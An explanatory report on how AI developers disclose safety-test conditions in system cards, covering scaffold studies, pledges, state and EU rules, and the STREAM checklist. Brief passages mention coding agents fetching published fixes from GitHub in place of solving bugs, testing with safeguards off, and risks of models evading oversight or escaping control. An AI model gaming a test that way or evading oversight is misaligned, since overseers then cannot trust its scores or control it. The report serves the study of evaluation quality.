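# Outside audits of AI system cards: do developers report how their tests were run?

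## What is a system card, and which test conditions change its results?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. Most major models now come with one, and it is often the only detailed account outsiders have of how the model did in safety tests before release. Outside researchers have begun to audit these documents, usually by recording which items on a checklist the developer disclosed. These audits cover only the published document and don't involve inspecting the company. The auditors look mainly for details of how the developer ran the tests, because the same model can do well or badly on the same test depending on the tester's setup.

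### From model cards to system cards

The idea dates from 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a one- or two-page "model card". They mainly wanted developers to report accuracy separately for different groups of people. Their examples were a classifier that detects smiles in photographs and another that rates comments for toxicity. Testing a classifier is fairly simple, because the tester gives it an input and compares its label with the right one.

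OpenAI later titled its documents for the image generator DALL·E 2 (2022) and for GPT-4 (2023) "system cards". The new name suits products that combine a model with filters, standing instructions, tools and monitoring. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI describes the monitoring it runs, as part of the service rather than the model, whenever outside users have the model work with tools.

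System cards have also grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas, including catastrophic risks, cyberattacks and the welfare of the model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, treats the card's 200-odd pages as routine. Anthropic wrote the card and ran most of the tests in-house, bringing in outside evaluators for some of them.

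*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and describes readers who use published results to decide whether to deploy a model, to assess it for a regulator or to support a scientific claim. All of these readers need to know how a result was produced, but mostly they cannot find out. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. That figure covers public reporting in general, so it gives a reason to look closely at system cards but does not show how often they omit these settings.

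### The conditions behind a score

Evaluation conditions are everything about how a tester runs a test that can change its result. The audits look for about nine of them.

A system card's results depend on which version of the model was tested. A developer saves several snapshots during training, and may also keep a helpful-only model, which lacks the trained refusals, to measure what the model can do when it does not decline. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card uses final snapshots unless a section specifies otherwise. Even a careful tester can test the wrong version. Gringras (2026) had to discard 2,000 answers in *Safety Under Scaffolding* because they came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

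Whether safeguards are switched on is a separate test condition. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra classifiers that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A test without safeguards estimates what the model could do for someone who got around them, while a test with safeguards estimates what an ordinary user can get out of the product. Anthropic describes Mythos in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none, so readers have to check the section on each test to learn which safeguards were on.

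The scaffold, which much of the literature calls a harness, is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines it as three procedures, which can be written C, U and T. At step t, C turns the current state s_t (the history, the files and the remaining budget) into the text the model receives, c_t = C(s_t). The model m then draws an action from its distribution of responses, a_t ~ π_m(· | c_t). U carries out the action, returns an observation and updates the state, and T decides whether to stop. The model appears in only one of these steps, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

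Tools are the actions U can take for the model, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. Tools can change what a test measures. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents real software bugs to repair. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the network connection.

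The budget is the limit on tokens, time, steps or reasoning effort within one attempt. Two days after releasing the *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level reported for the model's best result on one benchmark from "max" to "high". The error was small, but anyone trying to reproduce the result from the original card would have used the wrong setting.

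An exclusion is a task, run, model version or whole test that the developer leaves out of the reported result. Scoring is the rule that turns an output into a number, for example by matching a letter against an answer key or using a second model to grade a paragraph. A rule-out threshold is the result below which a developer concludes that a dangerous capability is absent.

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, extra attempts or further training. It matters more in safety testing than in ordinary benchmarking because weak elicitation produces low scores, and a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is convenient for the developer. A developer who wants to advertise a coding model needs a high score, and so has good reason to elicit well.

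### Attempts: a worked example

A model's score can depend on how many attempts it gets at each task. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves task i with probability p_i on each independent attempt, pass@k is the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

If every task has a 10% chance of success per attempt, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If half the tasks have a 20% chance and the other half have none, pass@1 is still 10%, but pass@10 is half of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 45%. With 100 attempts, the success rate is nearly 100% in the first case and about 50% in the second.

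A score cannot be interpreted without its attempt rule, and a pass@1 score cannot be converted into a pass@10 score afterwards. A pass@1 of 10% is compatible with any pass@10 between 10% and 65%. Pass@10 is highest when the model has the same 10% chance of solving every task on each attempt, because the chance of success within k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, rises more slowly as the chance per attempt, p, increases. It is lowest when the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. To estimate pass@10, a tester has to make repeated attempts at each task. The standard estimate, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) for n attempts with c successes, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It gives the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success.

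The number of attempts, k, can determine whether a developer rules out a capability. If the developer rules it out for scores below 50%, both models in the example fall below that threshold at one attempt, but only the uneven one does at ten. The right k depends on the threat. A higher k makes sense when someone can easily check whether an attempt worked and try again, as with many software exploits.

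### How much scaffolds change measured safety

The largest controlled study of this question in 2026, by Gringras, tested six models (GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on four safety benchmarks. These covered social bias, common misconceptions, wrongly calibrated refusals, and sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model reasons, may call a tool, and reads the result. The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic that reviews the first answer. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, sends them to the model in separate calls, and combines the replies. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 runs.

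Two of the three scaffolds barely changed the share of safe answers on average. The pooled share was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences from direct questions were within the 2-percentage-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as equivalent to no effect. Map-reduce lowered the share to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

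Much of that loss seems to be an unintended effect of formatting. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model tended to drop the answer options when it split a question up. In a tracked sample of 150 questions, 75 included answer options, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to the worker calls did. Gringras then put the options back into the workers' prompts for 200 questions and five models. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. Llama 4 recovered nothing, so the missing options don't explain all of the loss.

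A second experiment tested question format directly, using 220 matched items, five models and 4,400 answers. Replacing multiple-choice options with free answers raised measured resistance to sycophancy from 33.7% to 53.3% and the bias score from 94.3% to 99.2%. It lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 9.2 points. It had no clear effect on questions about AI itself, but there were only ten of these, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. The scoring method also changed with the format. A program extracted the multiple-choice letters, while a language model judged the free answers. The differences therefore reflect format and scoring together, and do not show that models behave more safely without options.

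The scorer alone can change results considerably. On the refusal benchmark, Gringras compared a language-model judge with a simpler program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Using the simpler program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The DeepSeek finding, one of the four, went from a drop of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6.

The near-zero averages also combine large changes in opposite directions. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on sycophancy and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same items. The critic scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose passage contained the answer, although it looked harmless in the pooled figures. Scores rose slightly on the ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct.

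Gringras registered the main design in advance and logged the departures from it, including a configuration error that capped every response at 1,024 tokens when the plan allowed the scaffolds twice that. He built the test software mostly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and excluding Opus from the results reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points. The more serious limit is that the ReAct agent had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over its own prompt, so we can infer little from its null result about agents with real tools. The study also does not cover weapons or cyberattacks.

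### How much scaffolds change measured ability

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) did use real tools. GAIA consists of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace ran five models through three scaffolds on 139 questions (53 at the easier Level 1, 86 at Level 2), with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was ReAct, another had separate planner, actor and rater roles, and the third wrote a full plan before acting. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

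A software fault that affected only the Anthropic models caused many of the unfinished runs. Starace reported the results both with the faulty runs counted as wrong answers and with them left out. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold at Level 2.

| Model | Gap in points, faulty runs counted as wrong | Gap in points, faulty runs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
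| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

For Opus, one decision about exclusions doubles the headline effect, but at Level 1 it shrinks the gap from 13 points to 3. A developer could defend reporting either figure in a system card, and a reader who saw only one would not know about the other.

Opus scored 56% with ReAct, its worst result, and 84% with the planner-actor-rater design. The ReAct runs used a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so some of the 28-point gap may come from the tools rather than the loop. Contrary to two of Starace's predictions, more capable models were not less sensitive to the scaffold at Level 2, and planning ahead gave no reliable advantage on tasks with attached files.

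Agent scores also vary between identical runs, so differences between scaffolds need to be compared with that variation. In a small test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one set-up scored 73.3% on 15 tasks and 86.7% on an exact rerun, a difference of two tasks. The largest gap between scaffolds for any one model in that test was four tasks.

Liu and Han studied this problem by running seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and then repeating runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same scaffold. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models. The scaffold did matter for some models. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with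 one Qwen model, whose replies it left cut off at the output limit, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would miss a true difference of a dozen points about half the time, so the null result on the hard set is weaker evidence than the one on the larger set.

The nonprofit evaluator METR reached a similar conclusion about its own measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product did significantly better than METR's general-purpose scaffolds. When the results were resampled, Claude Code beat ReAct, one of those scaffolds, in only 50.7% of samples for Opus 4.5. Raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the estimated time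 horizon.

Other comparisons found larger differences between scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds, once on each of 274 office and software tasks. For nine models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one scaffold and 25.9 in another. In the paired runs Yao and colleagues examined, it picked unsuitable tools or failed to resume work after a tool call had been repaired. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the choice of scaffold changed pass rates on 50 tasks by 0 to 8 points, about as much as a model upgrade did (4 to 10), while the number of tokens used per solved task differed 40-fold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of nearly 48 points for a single model on older leaderboards. Liu and Han object that most published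 comparisons rest on one run per combination of model and scaffold.

The share of score variation attributed to the scaffold also depends on how it is calculated. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 runs, and attribute about a quarter of the variation in scores to the scaffold and its interaction with the model. Gringras attributes 0.5% to the scaffold and 15.1% to the choice of benchmark. The two scaffold figures do not really conflict, because Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks within each type of work before calculating the shares, and they included the interaction with the model, which also accounts for most of Gringras's large effects.

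The largest score differences came from conditions that changed the task or the definition of success: the question format and its scorer (up to about 20 points), the treatment of failed runs (14 points for Opus), and scaffolds that lost part of the question or that a particular model could not operate. The number of attempts also belongs in this group, because more attempts mathematically raise the chance of at least one success. Scores usually changed little when one competent scaffold replaced another on coding tasks, or when an already generous token budget was increased. But these are averages over models, and a system card covers one model, which may differ from the average. None of these studies varied the safeguard state, which may be the most important condition in a test of misuse, so they give no estimate of its effect.

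### Disclosure, test quality and inference

Audits of system cards often conflate three questions: whether the developer disclosed a condition, whether the test was any good, and whether the developer's conclusion follows from the result. The answers can differ. If Liu and Han had kept their early runs and stated that the agents had web access, their disclosure would have been complete, but the test would still have measured how well an agent finds a published answer. Similarly, a sound, well-documented test that allows one attempt per task does not support a claim about an attacker who can try a hundred times. Most checklists, including the STREAM checklist for chemical and biological tests, mainly address disclosure, so a high score on one is not evidence that the test was good or that the conclusion follows from the result.

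All three come up in one case in the Fable 5.1 card. Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign, and the helpful-only version scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic disclosed the model version and the result. It also questioned the test, which used simulated people as targets and appeared to be saturated (too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones), and classified the result as inconclusive. That is reasonable for a weak test, but a low score against simulated targets would have been just as poor a basis for reassurance.

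## What did developers promise to report, and what do the rules require?

AI developers have agreed to three sets of voluntary safety pledges since 2023, two with the White House and one at a summit in Seoul. Over the same period, the European Union and three US states have passed laws that carry fines. Most of these texts call for some public account of a model's tests or risks. None requires a developer to publish the scaffold, the number of attempts or the runs it left out of the result. The EU's code of practice covers many such details, but only in a report to the regulator.

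| Text | Applies from | What the developer publishes | What it gives to others in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | A report on each significant new model, with its safety tests and limitations | Risk information, to governments and other companies |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 (safety framework due February 2025) | A safety framework; the model's capabilities and limitations | More detail, to home governments "as appropriate" |
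| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | A summary of the model report, where the risk makes one necessary | The full model report, including how each test was run |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
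| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 (audits from 2028) | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California, plus unredacted material for the auditor |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 (first deadlines 31 December) | A roadmap for safety controls | Auditors' reports, to a committee of the company's own board |

Several of these texts also call for a description of the safeguards on the released product. A developer can describe those in full without stating which ones were active during a given test.

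### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the first set of voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to publish a report on every significant new public model, covering their safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. This is the clearest promise of a system card in any of the voluntary texts. It applied only to models more powerful than the leading ones of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. A company could have satisfied it by listing its tests and scores, without explaining how it ran the tests.

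The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at the start. Seven were the companies that had made the first White House pledges. The other nine were IBM and xAI from the US, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists others that had joined by February 2025.

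The main document the signatories promised to publish was a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. It was due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The wording on individual models is much looser. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI policy, companies affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Paragraph VII adds "public transparency" on how they carry out their other commitments, including risk assessment. Neither passage mentions a system card, a publication date or how a test was run.

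Paragraph VII also has two exceptions. A company may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should then share the details with "trusted actors" such as its home government, as appropriate. The text does not specify which details to share or who decides what is appropriate. Belfield (2025) discusses what to share at the training stage in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

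The signatories also kept the right to change their approach, provided they explain the change publicly. Their frameworks have changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near a danger threshold. Those pledges concerned development rather than reporting, but a company can just as easily revise a reporting promise in its own framework.

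### The EU code

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Developers can show that they comply with it by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

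That chapter applies to the most capable models, and it comes closest to requiring what the audits look for. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market, although it may take up to 15 more working days in some circumstances. The report must include all the evaluation results relevant to the model's serious risks. For each evaluation, the developer must explain how it ran the test, which tasks it used, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. The code does not list the number of attempts separately, but a developer could hardly explain how it ran a test without giving that number.

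Much less of this has to reach the public. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only if and as far as it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the developer may remove commercially sensitive material. A regulator in Brussels may therefore know how many attempts a model had on a test even when the developer publishes the score without that number. The code is useful to someone who wants to know whether the developer recorded its test conditions at all, but it gives an outside reader of the card very little information.

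### The three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, with amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law (Gluck, 2026), and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315.

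The three laws share a core, and the amended New York bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shows how it works. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who releases one must publish a "transparency report" before or at the moment of release. For most developers this need only contain basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A "large" developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of four things:

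- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow the framework

A system card that contains this information counts as the report, so for large developers the card is now a legal filing as well as a customary publication. Under the New York act, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but private citizens cannot sue.

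The Californian reports are only required to give summaries, although Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes them as detailed. Under these laws, a large developer must use its framework to describe "in detail" how it sets and assesses its thresholds, uses third parties and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. But the framework describes general policy, so it could state that the company tests with strong elicitation while the card for a particular model omits the scaffold.

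New York's legislators found that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient" and called for standardised disclosures, but their act leaves the content of each summary to the developer. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, which may be able to specify that content. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Illinois encourages disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice but does not require them.

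These laws require developers to report less to the government in private than the European rules do. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large New York developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, such as the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. It must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. These documents are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. They don't contain the full test records behind a system card, so a state official who wanted to know how many attempts a model had would generally have to rely on the public card.

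Illinois is the exception. From 1 January 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states. Unlike the researchers' audits of system cards, these audits take place inside the company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. An auditor could therefore see the scaffold and the discarded runs. The auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, and the company must publish a redacted version of the report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. But a developer whose framework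 never mentions attempts or exclusions can comply without recording them well.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. In December, the White House listed SpaceX in xAI's place. The agreement has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

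The signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. The outsider assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the outsider's reports go to an independent committee of the company's board. The agreement does not provide for publishing these reports, and the auditor's task does not include checking the system card.

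In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

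The federal government also has a voluntary framework for official review of frontier models, which resulted from an executive order of 2 June 2026. Its terms are confidential. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether officials receive the test conditions that the cards leave out.

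### Cards that came late or never came

Several releases in 2025 raised doubts about whether developers were keeping their voluntary pledges. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. Google's reply is defensible under the Seoul text, which requires a risk assessment before deployment but sets no date for reporting it. Its explanation is harder to reconcile with the 2023 pledge, which covered public releases, because a model that anyone can use in an app is public even if the company calls it experimental.

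OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". A month later the company published some GPT-4.1 results on a new web page of safety evaluations, including tests for harmful content and attempts to get round the model's refusals. The 2023 and Seoul commitments apply only to models at or beyond the frontier, and they let each company judge where the frontier is. GPT-4.1 was weaker than OpenAI's best reasoning models, so the spokesperson's explanation fits the wording. Under the same wording, a company can release a widely used model without a card and not breach either commitment.

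OpenAI did publish a card for an earlier product, the research agent deep research, but 23 days after its launch on 2 February 2025. The first users were subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan, and the card came out when the company extended access to a cheaper one.

xAI had the longest delay. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. Meanwhile, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but that does not explain why it had not published them. xAI had not joined the 2023 commitments and was bound only by the looser Seoul text. It had been late in meeting those commitments too. It produced a draft safety framework for the Paris summit, but missed its own May deadline for the final version and published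 it in August.

Under the state laws, a frontier developer must now publish at or before release, so a delay of three or six weeks would be a violation for any model the laws cover. Coverage depends on training compute, so companies no longer decide for themselves which models count as "frontier". However, developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders will often be unable to check whether a model is covered. Labelling a model "experimental" would probably not exempt it. The New York act exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and a chatbot open to the public is hard to describe that way.

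### What a developer can still leave out

Suppose a large developer has tested a new model for help with biological weapons. It could write that it assessed the model under its framework, that the result stayed below its threshold, that an outside firm took part, and that it added classifiers to the product. That one paragraph would plausibly satisfy all three state laws for that risk. The reader would not learn which snapshot the developer tested, whether it was a helpful-only version, what tools and budget it had, how many attempts it made, or how many runs the developer discarded. The developer also would not have to admit to withholding anything, because the New York act requires an explanation for redactions from a published document, not for details that were never included.

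State law can also let developers leave out whole tests. The New York act defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. The influence-campaign test that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 seems to fall outside this definition, so state law would not have required Anthropic to mention it. On the same reading, the law would not require a developer to mention a test of how much the model helps a human hacker who stays in charge. The EU code's broader list includes both manipulation and cyberattacks, so a signatory would at least have to report such tests to the AI Office.

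The strongest legal check on selective reporting may be a general ban on misleading statements. The New York act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large ones from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. In the earlier example, a model scores 10% with one attempt and 65% with ten, against a threshold of 50%. A developer that ran both versions and reported only that the model scored below the threshold would be taking a real legal risk. A developer that ran only the one-attempt version would be much safer, because the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The rule could therefore deter companies from hiding high scores but also discourage them from running the tests that might produce those scores.

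## What does an item-by-item check of chemical and biological tests find?

The pledges and state laws let developers decide how much to publish about each test. In August 2025, eight researchers proposed a detailed checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. That October, three of them checked system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against it. Even the best-documented tests met only about half of the items that applied to them. None of the cards included enough detail about elicitation to earn even partial credit for it.

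### How STREAM works

The checklist is called STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version, set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a numerical score. Tegan McCaslin works independently. The other authors come from METR, Stanford University, the research organisation GovAI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that writes some of the tests developers use.

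They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had published in 2024. Each of the three lead authors drafted an expanded version, and the group merged the drafts and sent the result to 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real system cards, and the group reworded items in response to their feedback.

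STREAM has 28 items in six categories:

- Threat relevance (3 items): what the test measures, which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and an example question.
- Test construction and grading (9): the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or models graded the answers.
- Elicitation (3): the model version, the safeguards, and the methods used to bring out the model's ability.
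- Performance (3): the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
- Baselines (5): how human experts did on the same test, or another comparison if there is no human score.
- Interpretation (5): the developer's conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, forecasts, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements among them.

Every item has a "minimum" and a longer list for "full credit". A card earns half a point if it contains everything in the minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the rest. A card that contains only part of the minimum earns nothing. Under the main elicitation item, for example, a card that describes the prompts and tools but not how many answers the tester sampled gets zero. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it earns full credit on all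 28 items. They think a developer could cover many of the items in a few sentences each, and they provide a three-page template.

Developers can withhold sensitive details, such as a method for getting around safeguards, and still earn the credit. The card has to state that they gave the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party has to vouch for the details. Outside testing alone does not meet this requirement. In its o3 card, OpenAI reports giving the US and UK government institutes early access to test the model's biological capabilities. The institutes could then run their own tests, but STREAM would require a statement from them about whatever OpenAI had left out of its account of its tests.

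Only information in the card itself counts. If a benchmark's designers have published expert scores in a paper and the developer does not repeat them, the card loses credit. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, and a busy official may well not know that the paper exists. A low STREAM result can therefore mean that the card omits information published elsewhere, information that nobody outside the company has, or both.

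### The items on test conditions

STREAM covers most of the evaluation conditions that can change a score. The table shows what a card must include about each.

| Condition | Required for half a point | Also required for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether any matched the released one | If none did, an estimate of the difference in ability |
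| Safeguards | Which were on in each test, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they did not |
| Prompts, scaffold, tools, attempts | A brief account of each | A detailed account, with example prompts where possible |
| Budget | Nothing | Limits on time or tokens |
| Excluded questions | The number of questions used | The size of the full test, and how the developer chose the subset |
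| Scoring | The answer format | Unusual scoring rules, and changes to the designers' method |
| Rule-out threshold | Whether the score could be strong evidence either way | The threshold, the reason for it, and whether the developer set it before testing |
| Uncertainty and runs | A margin of error, with its confidence level | The number of runs |

The model version needs its own item because testers cannot assume that a version without safeguards will score highest. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's card for o1, in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. The extra training that removes refusals may also damage a model's abilities. Anthropic found something similar with Claude 4. The final versions, with their normal training, scored higher than the helpful-only versions on a long virology task that involved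 designing genetic sequences and laboratory protocols.

On a second virology task, Anthropic reported the best performance across several model snapshots. For Claude Sonnet 4, it also used a helpful-only version for the part of the task that the main model refused. Anthropic disclosed both choices in a note under the chart. The score is a reasonable estimate of the most the model could do, but no single version of Sonnet 4 achieved it. Without the note, a reader would have taken it for the score of one model.

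The safeguards item also covers refusals, which can lower a score even when the model knows the answers. For full credit, the developer should report how much refusals affected the test, if they did.

The third elicitation item is the broadest, since it covers prompts, sampling, scaffolds, tools and any extra training for the test. McCaslin and colleagues justify the detail by citing a 2023 study, which found that individual techniques, such as training a model to use tools or prompting it to reason step by step, could raise its scores enough to rival much larger models. A developer that reports only "custom fine-tuning" tells readers very little, because they also need to know the data and methods. One weakness, visible in the table, is that a card can earn half a point without any information about the budget, although an agent that runs out of tokens can fail a task it would otherwise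 have solved.

STREAM has separate items for repeated attempts at a question and repeated runs of the whole test. Extra attempts raise a model's test score, while averaging over more runs only makes it steadier. A card that gives a 95% confidence interval but not the number of runs earns half a point on the uncertainty item.

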